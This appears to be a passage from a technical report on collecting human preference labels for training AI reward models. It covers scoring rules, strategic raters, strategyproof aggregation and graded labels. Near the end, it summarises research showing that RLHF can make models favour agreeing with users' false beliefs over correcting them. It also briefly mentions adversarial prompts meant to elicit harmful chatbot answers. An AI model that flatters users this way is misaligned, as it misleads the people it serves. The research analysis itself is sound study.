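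Under the update, every rater's new share is linear in the losses, so replacing the losses with estimates that are right on average leaves her expected share unchanged. The company can use 1 − S as the loss because the term 1 + r is the same for everyone and cancels when the company subtracts the average loss. This loss always lies between 0 and 1, and a rater maximises her expected share by betting exactly when her probability is above the threshold. Differences between raters' losses are half as large on this scale, so with ten raters and 10,000 pairs, the upper limit on expected regret, measured in quadratic loss, rises from 304 to about 607.

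Algorithms that run on estimated losses are common. One is EXP3, which Freeman and colleagues describe for settings where the company sees only one expert's forecast at a time. It replaces every expert's loss with an estimate that is right on average, but single estimates can be far off. For the rater at 0.45, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.36, which is larger than the loss itself, so it takes many pairs to tell good raters from mediocre ones.

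This regret limit applies to the raters' beliefs, which the company still can't see. It has only the bets to forecast the panel's verdict on a particular pair. If three raters believe 0.90, 0.45 and 0.45, the pooled forecast averages 0.60 but has a standard deviation of 0.25. The forecast can only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1, and it favours B 35% of the time. Adding raters reduces this noise but not the error from votes. The table uses the same mixture of beliefs and assumes that the true probability is 0.60.

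| Raters on the pair | Standard deviation of the pooled bets | Extra expected loss, bets | Extra expected loss, votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.065 | 0.071 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.071 |
| 300 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.071 |

With three raters, bets are hardly better than votes. The company can reduce the noise by spreading the thresholds across the scale. If ten raters all believe 0.60, and each gets a random threshold from a different tenth of the scale, exactly six of them bet. If the company assigns the tenths at random, each rater's threshold is still uniform and her incentive is the same. But most preference data has one to five raters per pair, and with so few raters a stated probability or a five-level label gives a much steadier forecast than bets do.

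### The formats side by side

In the table, "extra loss" is the most a format can add to the expected quadratic loss per pair, compared with an honest confidence report.

| Format | What the company learns | What it can score the report against | Use in the weighted-score update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence report | The probability | Any observable event | Direct |
| Five-level label with paid cut-offs | A range 0.2 wide | Any observable event | Direct, with extra loss up to 0.01 |
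| Vote or skip, cut-off two thirds | A range one third wide | Any observable event | Direct, with extra loss up to 0.028 |
| Bet against a random threshold | Whether the probability is above one random number | Any observable event | Unbiased losses, noisy forecasts |
| Vote plus forecast of votes | A vote, and a probability for other raters' votes | Other raters' votes | Forecast only |
| Plain vote | Whether the probability is above one half | Any observable event | Extra loss up to 0.0625, even after the best fixed conversion |

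### Two pairs, with confidence reports and with votes

Suppose a panel will judge every pair, and the company chooses confidence reports. For each pair, the three raters privately state the probability that the panel will prefer A. The company averages their reports, weighted by their shares of influence, and the panel then gives its verdict. The weighted-score formula updates the shares from the raters' quadratic losses. The learning rate is 0.5, the largest that Freeman and colleagues allow, so that two pairs are enough to show a change. The panel prefers A in the first pair and B in the second.

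| With confidence reports | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | |
| Report on pair 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Loss when the panel prefers A | 0.010 | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.160 |
| Share after pair 1 | 36.6% | 31.7% | 31.7% | |
| Report on pair 2 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Loss when the panel prefers B | 0.303 | 0.040 | 0.123 | 0.141 |
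| Share after pair 2 | 34.0% | 33.6% | 32.3% | |

On the first pair, Rater 1's loss is 0.195 below the average, so her share grows by half of that, or 9.75%, from 33.3% to 36.6%. On the second pair, she leans slightly the wrong way and loses part of that gain.

If the same raters hold the same beliefs but can only vote, the company has to enter each vote as 1 or 0.

| With votes | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Pooled |
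|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | |
| Vote on pair 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Loss when the panel prefers A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.444 |
| Share after pair 1 | 44.4% | 27.8% | 27.8% | |
| Vote on pair 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Loss when the panel prefers B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.198 |
| Share after pair 2 | 32.1% | 34.0% | 34.0% | |

Votes shift influence much more sharply than confidence reports do, because a rater who gave the correct response a probability of 0.45 takes the same loss as one who was certain of the wrong answer. Each rater voted correctly once, but Rater 1 ends with the smallest share of influence even though her stated beliefs had the lowest total loss. The total loss of the pooled forecasts is 0.30 with confidence reports and 0.64 with votes. Treating each vote as a probability of 0.7 for the chosen response would lower the total for votes to 0.52.

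This example uses made-up beliefs to show a rater who is confident when right and hesitant when wrong. Raters who are equally sure every time would lose much less by voting. Two verdicts are far too few to tell who is the better judge.

### What the protocol assumes

The panel's verdict has to be what the company wants to predict, and someone has to pay for it. The company could again save money by having the panel judge only one random pair in fifty, but the shares would change only on those pairs. With ten raters and 10,000 pairs, that leaves about 200 verdicts, and the limit on regret rises from 0.030 to about 0.21 per pair. Always forecasting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 per pair, so the limit would guarantee very little until the company had collected several hundred thousand pairs.

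Every rater must also judge every pair, since the update compares their losses on the same event. They have to report privately and before the verdict. If the panel can declare a tie, the company needs either a separate probability for a tie or a rule for excluding tied pairs.

Raters must hold something close to a probability and care enough about their next share of influence to report it. With three equal shares and a learning rate of 0.5, reporting 0.55 instead of 0.45 lowers a rater's influence by about a tenth of a percentage point on average, and by less at the lower rates that suit long series. A prize drawn with the binarized rule could add a money incentive to report honestly. The honesty guarantee also requires that raters look only one pair ahead and have no interest in which response wins or in what the trained model does afterwards.

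## Raters who want to change the trained model

Every guarantee for paid reports so far assumes that a rater cares only about the payment or her influence as a rater, but some raters care about what the trained model does. The student in the first section wanted a college-admissions chatbot to mention the Pell Grant. Suppose response A mentions it. The company asks ten raters how likely an expert panel is to prefer A, and trains on the average. If raising that average from 0 to 1 is worth $1 to the student, raising her own report from 0 to 1 is worth 10 cents, because she is one of the ten raters.

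### How far a stake moves a paid report

Call that 10 cents s, and suppose the company pays m × (1 − quadratic loss), so that m is the most a rater can earn on the pair. A student who believes p and reports q expects a total of

m × [1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²] + s × q

Raising q slightly gains her s per unit of report and costs her 2m(q − p) per unit in expected pay. The two balance at

q = p + s/(2m)

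With m at 50 cents and s at 10 cents, the rater reports a probability 0.10 higher than the one she believes, whatever that is. The misreport costs her half a cent in expected pay and gains her one cent through the model. Even a tiny stake moves her report a little, because the penalty grows very slowly near the honest answer.

Now suppose the company asks for votes, pays m for a vote that matches the panel, and counts each vote as 1 or 0 in the same average. Voting for A is worth mp + s to her, and voting for B is worth m(1 − p). She votes for A when

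p > 1/2 − s/(2m)

The same stake moves her cut-off from 0.50 to 0.40 and leaves the rest of her voting unchanged.

| Belief that the panel prefers A | Confidence report with the stake | Honest vote | Vote with the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | B | B |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | B | B |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | B | A |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | A | A |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | A | A |

A rater at 0.95 would like to report 1.05 but can't go above 1. Everyone with this stake and a belief above 0.90 therefore reports 1, and the company can't tell them apart. Nobody with this stake reports less than 0.10. If s reaches 2m, or $1 here, confidence reports are uninformative because everyone reports 1. Votes stop being informative at half that stake, because everyone votes for A once s equals m. For a rater who favours B, s is negative and all the shifts reverse. Under the logarithmic rule, the shift is (s/m) × q × (1 − q),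 which shrinks towards both ends, so a rater who has any doubt never reports 1.

The derivation assumes that the rater wants the most money on average, that every extra point in the pooled number is worth the same to her, and that her report can't affect the panel. It would change if she cared only about which response came out ahead.

Hiring more raters doesn't make honest reporting cheaper. With a hundred raters instead of ten, the student's s falls to 1 cent, but the company has to pay a hundred people. If every rater would value the full change in the average at $1, the maximum payments must total $50 per pair to keep each report within 0.01 of the rater's belief, regardless of the number of raters.

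### When votes are easier to sway

A stake changes only the votes of raters near the cut-off, so whether votes are the safer format depends on how many raters are near it. In the table, every rater has the student's stake, and the shift is again 0.10.

| Raters' beliefs | Rise in the average confidence report | Rise in the share voting for A |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.095 | 0.10 |
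| Spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Half at 0.1, half at 0.9 | 0.10 | 0 |

The stake has no effect on votes when most raters are sure of their answer, but on a close pair it can turn an even split into a unanimous vote for A. If only the second of the three raters who believe 0.90, 0.45 and 0.45 has the stake, she switches her vote to A and reverses the majority. If she reported her confidence instead, the stake would raise the average only from 0.60 to 0.63.

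In the first section, the same rater reported 0.10 instead of 0.45 to help B, but nobody was paying her for accuracy. If she were paid up to 50 cents for accuracy, she would lower her report that much only if lowering it were worth 35 cents per unit to her.

### Charging raters for the harm they do to others

Park and colleagues ask raters to divide probability among the candidate responses. These reports express taste, so a panel's verdict can't be used to keep them honest. In the paper's model, a rater wants the pooled result to be as close as possible to her own opinion.

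To pool the reports, the company raises each rater's probability for a response to a power α, sums the results and raises the sum to the power 1/α. It then rescales the totals to add up to 1 across the responses. With α = 1 this is the ordinary average, and for α = 0 Park and colleagues use the geometric mean. As α falls further, the lowest probability counts for more, and in the limit each response gets, before rescaling, the probability of the rater who likes it least. A developer might want this to avoid answers that some group strongly dislikes. Park and colleagues show that, if the probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model and raters' rewards share a common bound, pooling the probabilities this way is equivalent to pooling the rewards with the same α.

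Their example of manipulation uses the limiting rule. One rater gives A 0.6 and B 0.4, and all the others give A 0.2 and B 0.8. The minimums are 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, which rescale to 1/3 and 2/3. If the first rater instead reports 13/15 for A and 2/15 for B, the minimum for B drops to 2/15 and the pooled result for A becomes 0.2/(0.2 + 2/15), or 0.6. This matches her own opinion exactly, however many raters disagree with her. With an ordinary average of ten raters, she could raise the result for A only from 0.24 to 0.28, even by reporting 1.

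The proposed remedy is to charge each rater for the harm she does to the others. The company chooses the pooled result with the smallest total distance from all the reports. A rater's charge is the total distance of the other raters' reports from that result, minus the smallest total they could have had without her. The idea comes from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism in auction theory, where a bidder pays for the loss her presence causes the other bidders.

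Suppose three raters have opinions of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for A, and we measure distance as the squared difference. This measure is simpler than the distances Park and colleagues use, and it makes the pooled result the average.

| Report of the rater at 0.6 | Pooled result | Distance from her own opinion | Charge | Total cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.071 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.018 | 0.142 | 0.160 |

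Without the charge she would report 1, but with it she does best to report 0.6. Her distance plus the charge equals her own distance plus everyone else's, minus an amount she can't affect. The company's rule minimises the distance for her report plus everyone else's, so if she reports her true opinion, the rule minimises what she wants to minimise. This is true whatever the others report, so honesty is a dominant strategy, unlike in peer prediction.

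For each finite α, Park and colleagues also find a distance that makes their pooling rule the best choice, so the theorem covers all of these rules. It does not cover the minimum rule in their example, where the matching distance becomes infinite.

The charge has to be in money, but raters expect to be paid. Park and colleagues suggest that a government agency regulating large models could impose the charge as a tax, or that a company could build it into raters' pay. A flat fee minus the charge would preserve the incentive, because the fee doesn't depend on the report. But raters with unusual opinions would earn less. In the three-rater example, the honest rater at 0.6 pays 0.036 and each of the others pays 0.009. If dissenters stopped taking the work, the company would lose the opinions it was trying to include.

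The charge also depends on how much each rater cares, and the proof assumes that all raters trade distance against money at the same rate. A rater who cares three times as much as the formula assumes would do best to report 0.92 instead of 0.6. The paper does not test how real raters would respond. Its experiments train personalised reward models and combine separate rewards for accuracy, coverage and coherence on Reddit summaries.

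### Honest comparisons without payments

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider payments often impractical and ask what a company can achieve with comparisons alone. They assume that a response has measurable features and that each rater weights each feature by how much she likes or dislikes it. The company estimates each rater's weights from her votes with the Bradley–Terry model, then looks for the model behaviour that gives raters the highest average reward. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by voting as though she had different weights, whatever the others do.

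A rater can exaggerate her preferences through a pattern of votes, though not through a single vote. Suppose one rater cares only about detail and another only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. Response A scores 0.5 on both features, and response B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both raters vote honestly, A wins with a total reward of 1 against 0.75 for B. If the first rater votes as though she disliked warmth as much as she likes detail, her reward for A appears to be 0, and A's total drops to 0.5. The company then chooses B, and her true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

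In the worst case, one such rater can do almost unlimited damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this for an existing method that maximises average reward. For example, everyone else might love response A, while response B is slightly useful to one rater and full of emoji, which nobody cares about. If that rater votes as though she adored emoji, the company picks B and the average reward falls nearly to zero.

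Making a method strategyproof has a price too. They prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of raters. More data doesn't help. The proof turns the raters into voters and the responses into candidates, then uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. According to this theorem, a strategyproof voting rule either always follows one particular voter or never chooses from more than two candidates. (A version for rules that use chance allows mixtures of the two kinds.)

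A rule that always follows one rater can choose a response that is much worse for the group. Suppose the first of ten raters values response A at 1 and B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. A rule that follows the first rater picks A, for a total reward of 1, when B would have given 9.99. A rule limited to two fixed responses does badly when everyone dislikes both. The theorem concerns rules without payments, so Park and colleagues' charge can secure both honesty and the best pooled result.

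Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case by assuming that the model can turn each feature up or down independently of the others. The best behaviour then depends only on whether each feature's combined weight is positive or negative. Their method uses the median of the raters' weights for a feature as its combined weight.

Suppose five raters' weights for detail are −0.6, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The average is 0.22, so the company would add detail. The rater at −0.6 could prevent this by voting as though her weight were −2, which brings the average down to −0.06. She couldn't do this if the company used the median, which stays at 0.2 however negative her vote is because she is already below it. The other four raters already get the added detail they want.

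If raters could state their weights directly, the method would be exactly strategyproof. But the company has to estimate the weights from votes, and an error can give a weight the wrong sign. The method also allows for this uncertainty by choosing the behaviour that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the votes. A rater may therefore still gain by lying, but the limit on her gain shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons she judges, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The limit is larger when her comparisons don't cover the full range of behaviour the trained model could show.

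The guarantee on average reward is less secure. The proof treats the median of many raters' weights as close to the average, which is true when the weights are spread symmetrically but not in general. If 60% of raters have a weight of 0.1 for detail and 40% have −0.9, the median is 0.1 and the average is −0.30, and adding more raters in the same proportions doesn't close the gap. The company would add detail that a large minority strongly dislikes. The independence assumption is also doubtful for text, because a chatbot can't become more detailed and much shorter at the same time.

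### Weighting raters by their record

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, also avoid payments, which they say involve complicated billing. Their raters report probabilities and gain influence over training by being accurate. In each period, such as a week, raters judge a batch of pairs, and the company trains on the weighted average of their reports. After deploying the model, it learns from customers which response in each pair they prefer. It then updates each rater's weight by applying the classic expert-learning rule to her average quadratic loss on the batch, so reporting honestly maximises her expected weight.

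With N raters and T periods, the regret is at most 3√(T ln N / 2). This bound is weak when each period is a week. With ten raters, it is 0.32 per week after 100 weeks, which is more than the loss of 0.25 from always forecasting one half, and it would take about 80 years to fall to 0.05. The bound covers the worst case, and the algorithm may learn much faster on ordinary data.

Hao and Duan also consider using the median report. They find that it fails in their setting, although it works for Kleine Buening and colleagues. The difference is in what the raters want. Suppose five raters believe 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. If the rater at 0.9 wants the result to be close to her own belief, as Kleine Buening and colleagues assume, she can't do better than reporting honestly, because the median stays at 0.4 even if she reports 1. If she wants the company to use her own report, as Hao and Duan assume,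 she does better to report 0.4, because 0.9 can't be the median.

If everyone reasons this way, all five may report the same number, and it can be any number. For example, if four raters report 0.5, the median is 0.5 whatever the fifth reports, so nobody has a reason to change. Honest reports would not be enough either, because the median ignores who has been accurate. If one rater is always right and the median is often wrong, the regret grows in proportion to the number of periods. The plain average has the same defect.

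In simulations, the weights moved towards the more accurate raters, and the regret per period fell towards zero, whereas the regret from using the average or the median stayed above zero. The raters' preferences were random numbers, so the simulations don't test whether people would report honestly. The method also needs a customer verdict on every pair, and customers give that verdict after using a model that the reports helped to train.

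The honesty proof doesn't cover raters who want to use their weight to change the trained model rather than accumulate more of it. Kleine Buening and colleagues make a similar objection, that people care about how the final model behaves. Suppose ten equally influential raters judge 50 pairs a week for 100 weeks, with the learning rate that Hao and Duan recommend. Every week, the same rater reports 1 instead of 0.6 on the pair she cares about most. This moves the pooled number on that pair by 0.04 and reduces her weight by about 0.05%. After 100 weeks, she would have lost less than 5% of her weight.

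## What reward models gain from graded and probabilistic labels

When a company's raters are honest, work for a flat fee and don't care how the model turns out, asking them for a grade or a probability instead of a vote is worth the effort only if reward models trained on the richer answers judge responses better.

### Three formulas with hand-picked numbers

A plain vote for A adds −ln σ(d) to the training loss, where d is A's reward minus B's and σ is the logistic function. Afsharrad and colleagues describe three earlier methods that change this formula according to the rater's grade.

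| Method | Loss when the rater prefers A | Numbers, from the strongest grade down |
|---|---|---|
| Margin (Meta's Llama 2, 2023) | −ln σ(d − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaled loss (Nvidia's HelpSteer2, 2024) | −m × ln σ(d) | m = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft label (Apple, 2024) | −p × ln σ(d) − (1 − p) × ln σ(−d) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

The margin requires a larger reward gap for a stronger grade. At a gap of 2, a plain vote adds 0.13 to the loss, but a "significantly better" label with a margin of 3 adds 1.31. That label's loss drops to 0.13 only when the gap reaches 5.

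The scaled loss counts a strong grade as several votes. If one rater calls A significantly better and another calls B slightly better, the best-fitting reward gap is 0 when their votes count equally, and ln 3, or about 1.10, in A's favour when the votes have weights of 3 and 1. But if every label on a pair favours A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, with or without the weights, so no finite gap fits best.

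Soft labels remove that problem because the loss is smallest when σ(d) equals p. The gap d that minimizes the loss is therefore 2.94 for the strongest grade and 0.62 for the weakest. If the gap for a weakest-grade pair grows to 5, the loss rises from 0.65 to 1.76.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that all three methods lack a model of how people choose grades. Someone has to pick the numbers by intuition or trial and error, and start again whenever the company changes its scale.

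### Learning the cut-offs from data

Their alternative is ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It assumes that a rater perceives the reward gap with some random error and picks the grade whose range contains the perceived gap. A seven-level scale has six cut-offs between ranges, and training fits these and the rewards jointly.

Suppose the cut-offs are at −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and A's true lead is 1. If the errors follow the logistic distribution, the chance that the perceived gap falls below a cut-off c is σ(c − 1). Subtracting neighbouring values gives a 20% chance of "about the same", 24% of "slightly better", 20% of "better", 18% of "significantly better" and 18% for all the grades that favour B combined. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the grade the rater chose. With only two grades and a cut-off at zero, the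 method is the Bradley–Terry model.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested three versions. The symmetric version makes the cut-offs for B mirror those for A, which they prove is necessary if swapping the two responses only reverses the grade. The asymmetric version fits all six cut-offs separately. The all-threshold version drops the probability model and penalizes each cut-off that the reward gap is on the wrong side of, so an error of several levels is penalized more than an error of one.

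The experiments used three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each trained separately on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which both have seven-level human labels. Each resulting reward model was tested on how often it scored the better of two responses higher on two public tests, RewardBench and RM-Bench, for a total of twelve settings.

| Method | Average accuracy over the twelve settings | Settings in which it was best |
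|---|---|---|
| Learned cut-offs, symmetric | 71.1% | 7 |
| Scaled loss | 69.4% | 2 |
| Margin | 69.1% | 1 |
| Learned cut-offs, all-threshold | 68.0% | 1 |
| Learned cut-offs, asymmetric | 67.6% | 0 |
| Soft label | 66.8% | 1 |

The symmetric version leads by about two points, but the other two versions do worse than the margin and the scaled loss. Every run used the same random seed, so it's unclear how much of that lead is due to chance. The method also still needs some hand-tuning, because the best strength for its penalty on large cut-offs varied with the model and the dataset.

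The table also has no row for plain votes, because all six methods use the grades. Afsharrad and colleagues compare their method with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss only once, for the Llama model trained on HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, the plain model ranked 433 pairs wrongly and the symmetric version 282, a 35% reduction. When the plain model was wrong, its reward gap averaged 3.8 in favour of the worse response, against 0.5 for the symmetric version. Some of this reduction in the gap may come from the penalty, which keeps all reward gaps small, even on correctly ranked pairs. The drop in errors is harder to attribute to the penalty, and it is the best evidence here that grades from real people help, although it comes from one model and one dataset.

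Reward models can also be measured by how well they predict the grade itself. Afsharrad and colleagues report that, with the Llama model on HelpSteer3 validation data, the method predicted the rater's exact grade about 55% of the time and came within one level about 85% of the time. These results may overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers also used validation data to choose which version of each model to keep. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the method was exactly right 29.7% of the time and within one level 72.5% of the time. Picking one of the seven grades at random would be exactly right 14% of the time.

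The researchers also fitted cut-offs to reward models already trained with the three older formulas. The best of these was within one level on 48.7% of the test pairs. That comparison probably overstates the advantage of learning rewards and cut-offs together, because the researchers fitted the later cut-offs to the models' training pairs, where the reward gaps are likely to be larger than on new pairs.

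### The statistical case for finer labels

Liu and colleagues, who suggested telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would agree, explain why finer labels should help. Their argument needs one assumption, which they call the wisdom of the crowd. If 80% of the population prefers A, raters' labels, written as numbers from 0 to 1, must average 0.8. Votes meet this condition when raters are a random sample of the population, and the assumption is that labels on a finer scale have the same average.

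The training loss is the soft-label formula, which is linear in the label, so any two scales that satisfy the assumption lead to the same reward model with unlimited data. With limited data, they lead to different reward models because a finer label can be less noisy.

| Scale | Labels when 80% of people prefer A | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 80% give 1, 20% give 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
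| Three levels | 60% give 1, 40% give 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Five levels | 20% give 1, 80% give 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Liu and colleagues turn this into a proof using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit pure noise. A model that fits noise easily is more likely to learn chance patterns in its training data. Any label between 0 and 1 can be turned into a vote by tossing a coin with that probability, so a vote is a finer label plus a random toss. The toss can raise the complexity but never lower it. The proof doesn't establish how large the difference is or guarantee that five levels beat three.

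The table shows the least noisy labels the assumption allows, and real raters' labels will probably be noisier. In the last two rows, no rater favours B, although 20% of the public does. Suppose those 20% answer "B slightly better", or 0.25, and the others choose 0.75 or 1 in proportions that keep the average at 0.8. The variance on the five-level scale is then 0.085, about half that of votes but more than eight times the figure in the table.

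Raters who use grades to say how much they like a response would break the assumption that labels average to the share of the population that prefers A. If everyone thinks A is slightly better and gives it 0.75, the labels average 0.75, but the share who prefer A is 1. Instructing raters to give 0.75 when they think 75% of the population would prefer A would fix this, if they can estimate what other people think.

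Liu and colleagues tested the theory by simulating the finer labels, because their dataset of 80,000 comparisons recorded only which response was better. They took a 27-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data and, for each comparison, converted the difference between its scores for the two responses into a probability. They treated this probability as the population's true preference and used it to generate votes, three-level labels (0, 0.5, 1) and five-level labels (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1). In a fourth system, they trained on the probability. The two small models in the table had 1 and 2 billion parameters, and each figure is the average of five runs.

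| Label | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Vote | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |

On pairs from the same dataset, the differences between label types were no larger than the variation between runs. On RewardBench, which contains unfamiliar material, three-level labels beat votes by about 3.5 points. Going from three levels to five added 0.8 points for Llama and nothing for Gemma, so most of the gain came from adding a label for responses that were about equal.

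The researchers built the labels to satisfy the assumption, using the least noisy mixtures, as in the table of variances. The experiment therefore confirms that less noisy labels help, and its gains are probably close to the largest each scale could give. It did not test whether people's grades would average out correctly.

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether ties, which developers often discard, are worth keeping. They kept the total at 32,768 training pairs and replaced a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the clear comparisons with ties. On held-out pairs, models trained on the mixtures beat the model trained without ties by up to 1.7 points. On RewardBench, they ranged from 1.7 points better to 1.2 points worse. Training only on ties failed completely, as one would expect, because a model can fit them by giving every response the same score.

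### How often an answer wins, and by how much

Finer labels could also change which kind of answer a reward model favours. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study prompts in which the user holds a false belief, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. Some responses agree with the user and others correct the mistake. They prove that, even when preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, agreeing responses can beat corrections at a rate arbitrarily close to 100% and still earn a lower average reward.

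In a small example, every correction has a reward of 0. Of the agreeing responses, 80% are harmless flattery that beats a correction 70% of the time, so their reward is 0.85. The other 20% endorse something dangerous and win only 1% of the time, so their reward is −4.60. Agreeing responses win 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.01, or 56% of comparisons. But their average reward is 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.2 × 4.60, or −0.24, which is lower than the reward for corrections.

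The sign of the average depends on how often the dangerous responses lose. If they won 10% of the time instead of 1%, the average would be +0.24. It takes many votes to tell these two cases apart. With five votes on a pair, a dangerous response would lose all five 95% of the time if its win rate were 1%, and 59% of the time if it were 10%. A single "much worse" from a rater who uses the scale carefully could be as informative as many votes.

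The average reward doesn't fully determine the outcome either, because training a language model on the rewards favours the highest-scoring responses. In the standard idealised version, training multiplies each response's probability by e^(β × reward) and rescales, where β measures how strongly the developer optimises for reward. If half the responses agree with the user at the start, the share falls very slightly, to 49.9%, when β is 0.1. When β is 1, it rises to 65%, because the model drops the dangerous answers and keeps the popular flattery. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap in average reward determines whether the share rises or falls only when β is small.

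They also measured the gap in three public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts containing a user's mistake, responses that agreed with the mistake had a higher average reward than responses that corrected it. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The researchers used different instructions to generate the agreeing and correcting responses, so part of the gap may reflect style.

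The same question of frequency against strength arises when raters differ from one another. In the Pell Grant example, suppose the information is worth 5 to the 20% of students who have low incomes and −0.1 to each of the others, whose time it wastes. The average value of including it is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92. Low-income students mark the response with the information "significantly better", and the rest mark it "slightly worse".

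| What the company trains on | Best-fitting reward gap for including the grant |
|---|---|
| Votes | −1.39 |
| Soft labels (0.95 and 0.25) | −0.45 |
| Scaled loss (weights 3 and 1) | −0.29 |

The grades reduce the error but don't correct it, because the top grade counts for at most three times as much as "slightly", while the student's interest is fifty times as large. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Fitting a model to numerical values stated by raters does recover the ranking. Comparisons are enough when the differences between raters behave like the same random noise on every response.

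Numerical values help only if one rater's 5 means the same as another's. They also give the most influence to whoever states the largest numbers, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### What plain comparisons have in their favour

Reading two long answers takes up most of the time in a comparison, so an extra click should add little. If a vote takes 60 seconds and a grade takes 65, the company gets about 8% fewer labels for the same money. On a pair that several raters judge, the grade is worth the extra time if it lowers the variance of a label by more than 8%. A stated probability could take much longer if the rater has to stop and think about it. These times are invented for illustration, and a company would have to measure its own.

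Raters also interpret the words on a scale differently, which affects their grades but not their votes. If a rater who calls every clear win "significantly better" judges mostly programming questions, a model trained on the grades will fit larger reward gaps for code than for poetry, even if the real differences are the same size. When responses are scored separately, some raters also give higher scores than others. This cancels out when the same person scores both responses, but not when different people do.

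Afsharrad and colleagues found some evidence that learned cut-offs tolerate errors of this kind. When they moved some or all of the labels by one level, average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. When they replaced a quarter of the labels with random ones, accuracy stayed about the same. But shared cut-offs can't correct habits that differ between raters.

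Shah and Zhou cite psychologists' finding that people are more consistent when they compare items than when they rate them, which also favours votes. But grades can still help a developer decide which comparisons to trust, even if training then uses only the direction of the preference. In the study of chatbot memory, "much better" judgments were more consistent than the rest.

Confidence reports can distort the reward gap a model learns, even when every rater honestly picks a side. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B, so the correct reward gap is 1.39. If each rater reports 0.95 for her preferred side, the reports for A average 0.77 and the fitted gap is 1.21. If each reports 0.65, the average is 0.59 and the gap is 0.36. Overconfidence does little harm here, because a vote is equivalent to the most confident report possible, 0 or 1, and votes average to the correct 0.8. Caution does much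 more harm, and the students tested by Danz and colleagues gave reports closer to the middle when they saw how the payments worked.

Neither training study paid anyone for accurate grades. Liu and colleagues simulated their labels, and Afsharrad and colleagues reused existing ones. Shah and Zhou paid workers according to their stated confidence, but only on questions that had correct answers. The evidence on paying for honest confidence therefore comes from a different kind of task than the evidence on training reward models.

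Plain votes already contain some of the information that grades would provide. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a spread of possible scores instead of a single score, so that responses raters disagree about get a wide spread. They used data from Anthropic, in which raters had been asked to choose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The models were trained on the votes without any indication of which question each rater had answered.

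The researchers then tried prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one on 25.1% of these prompts. A model that gives each response a range of scores, and judges it by the low end, did so on 13.4%. On ordinary prompts, this model picked the more helpful response 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.
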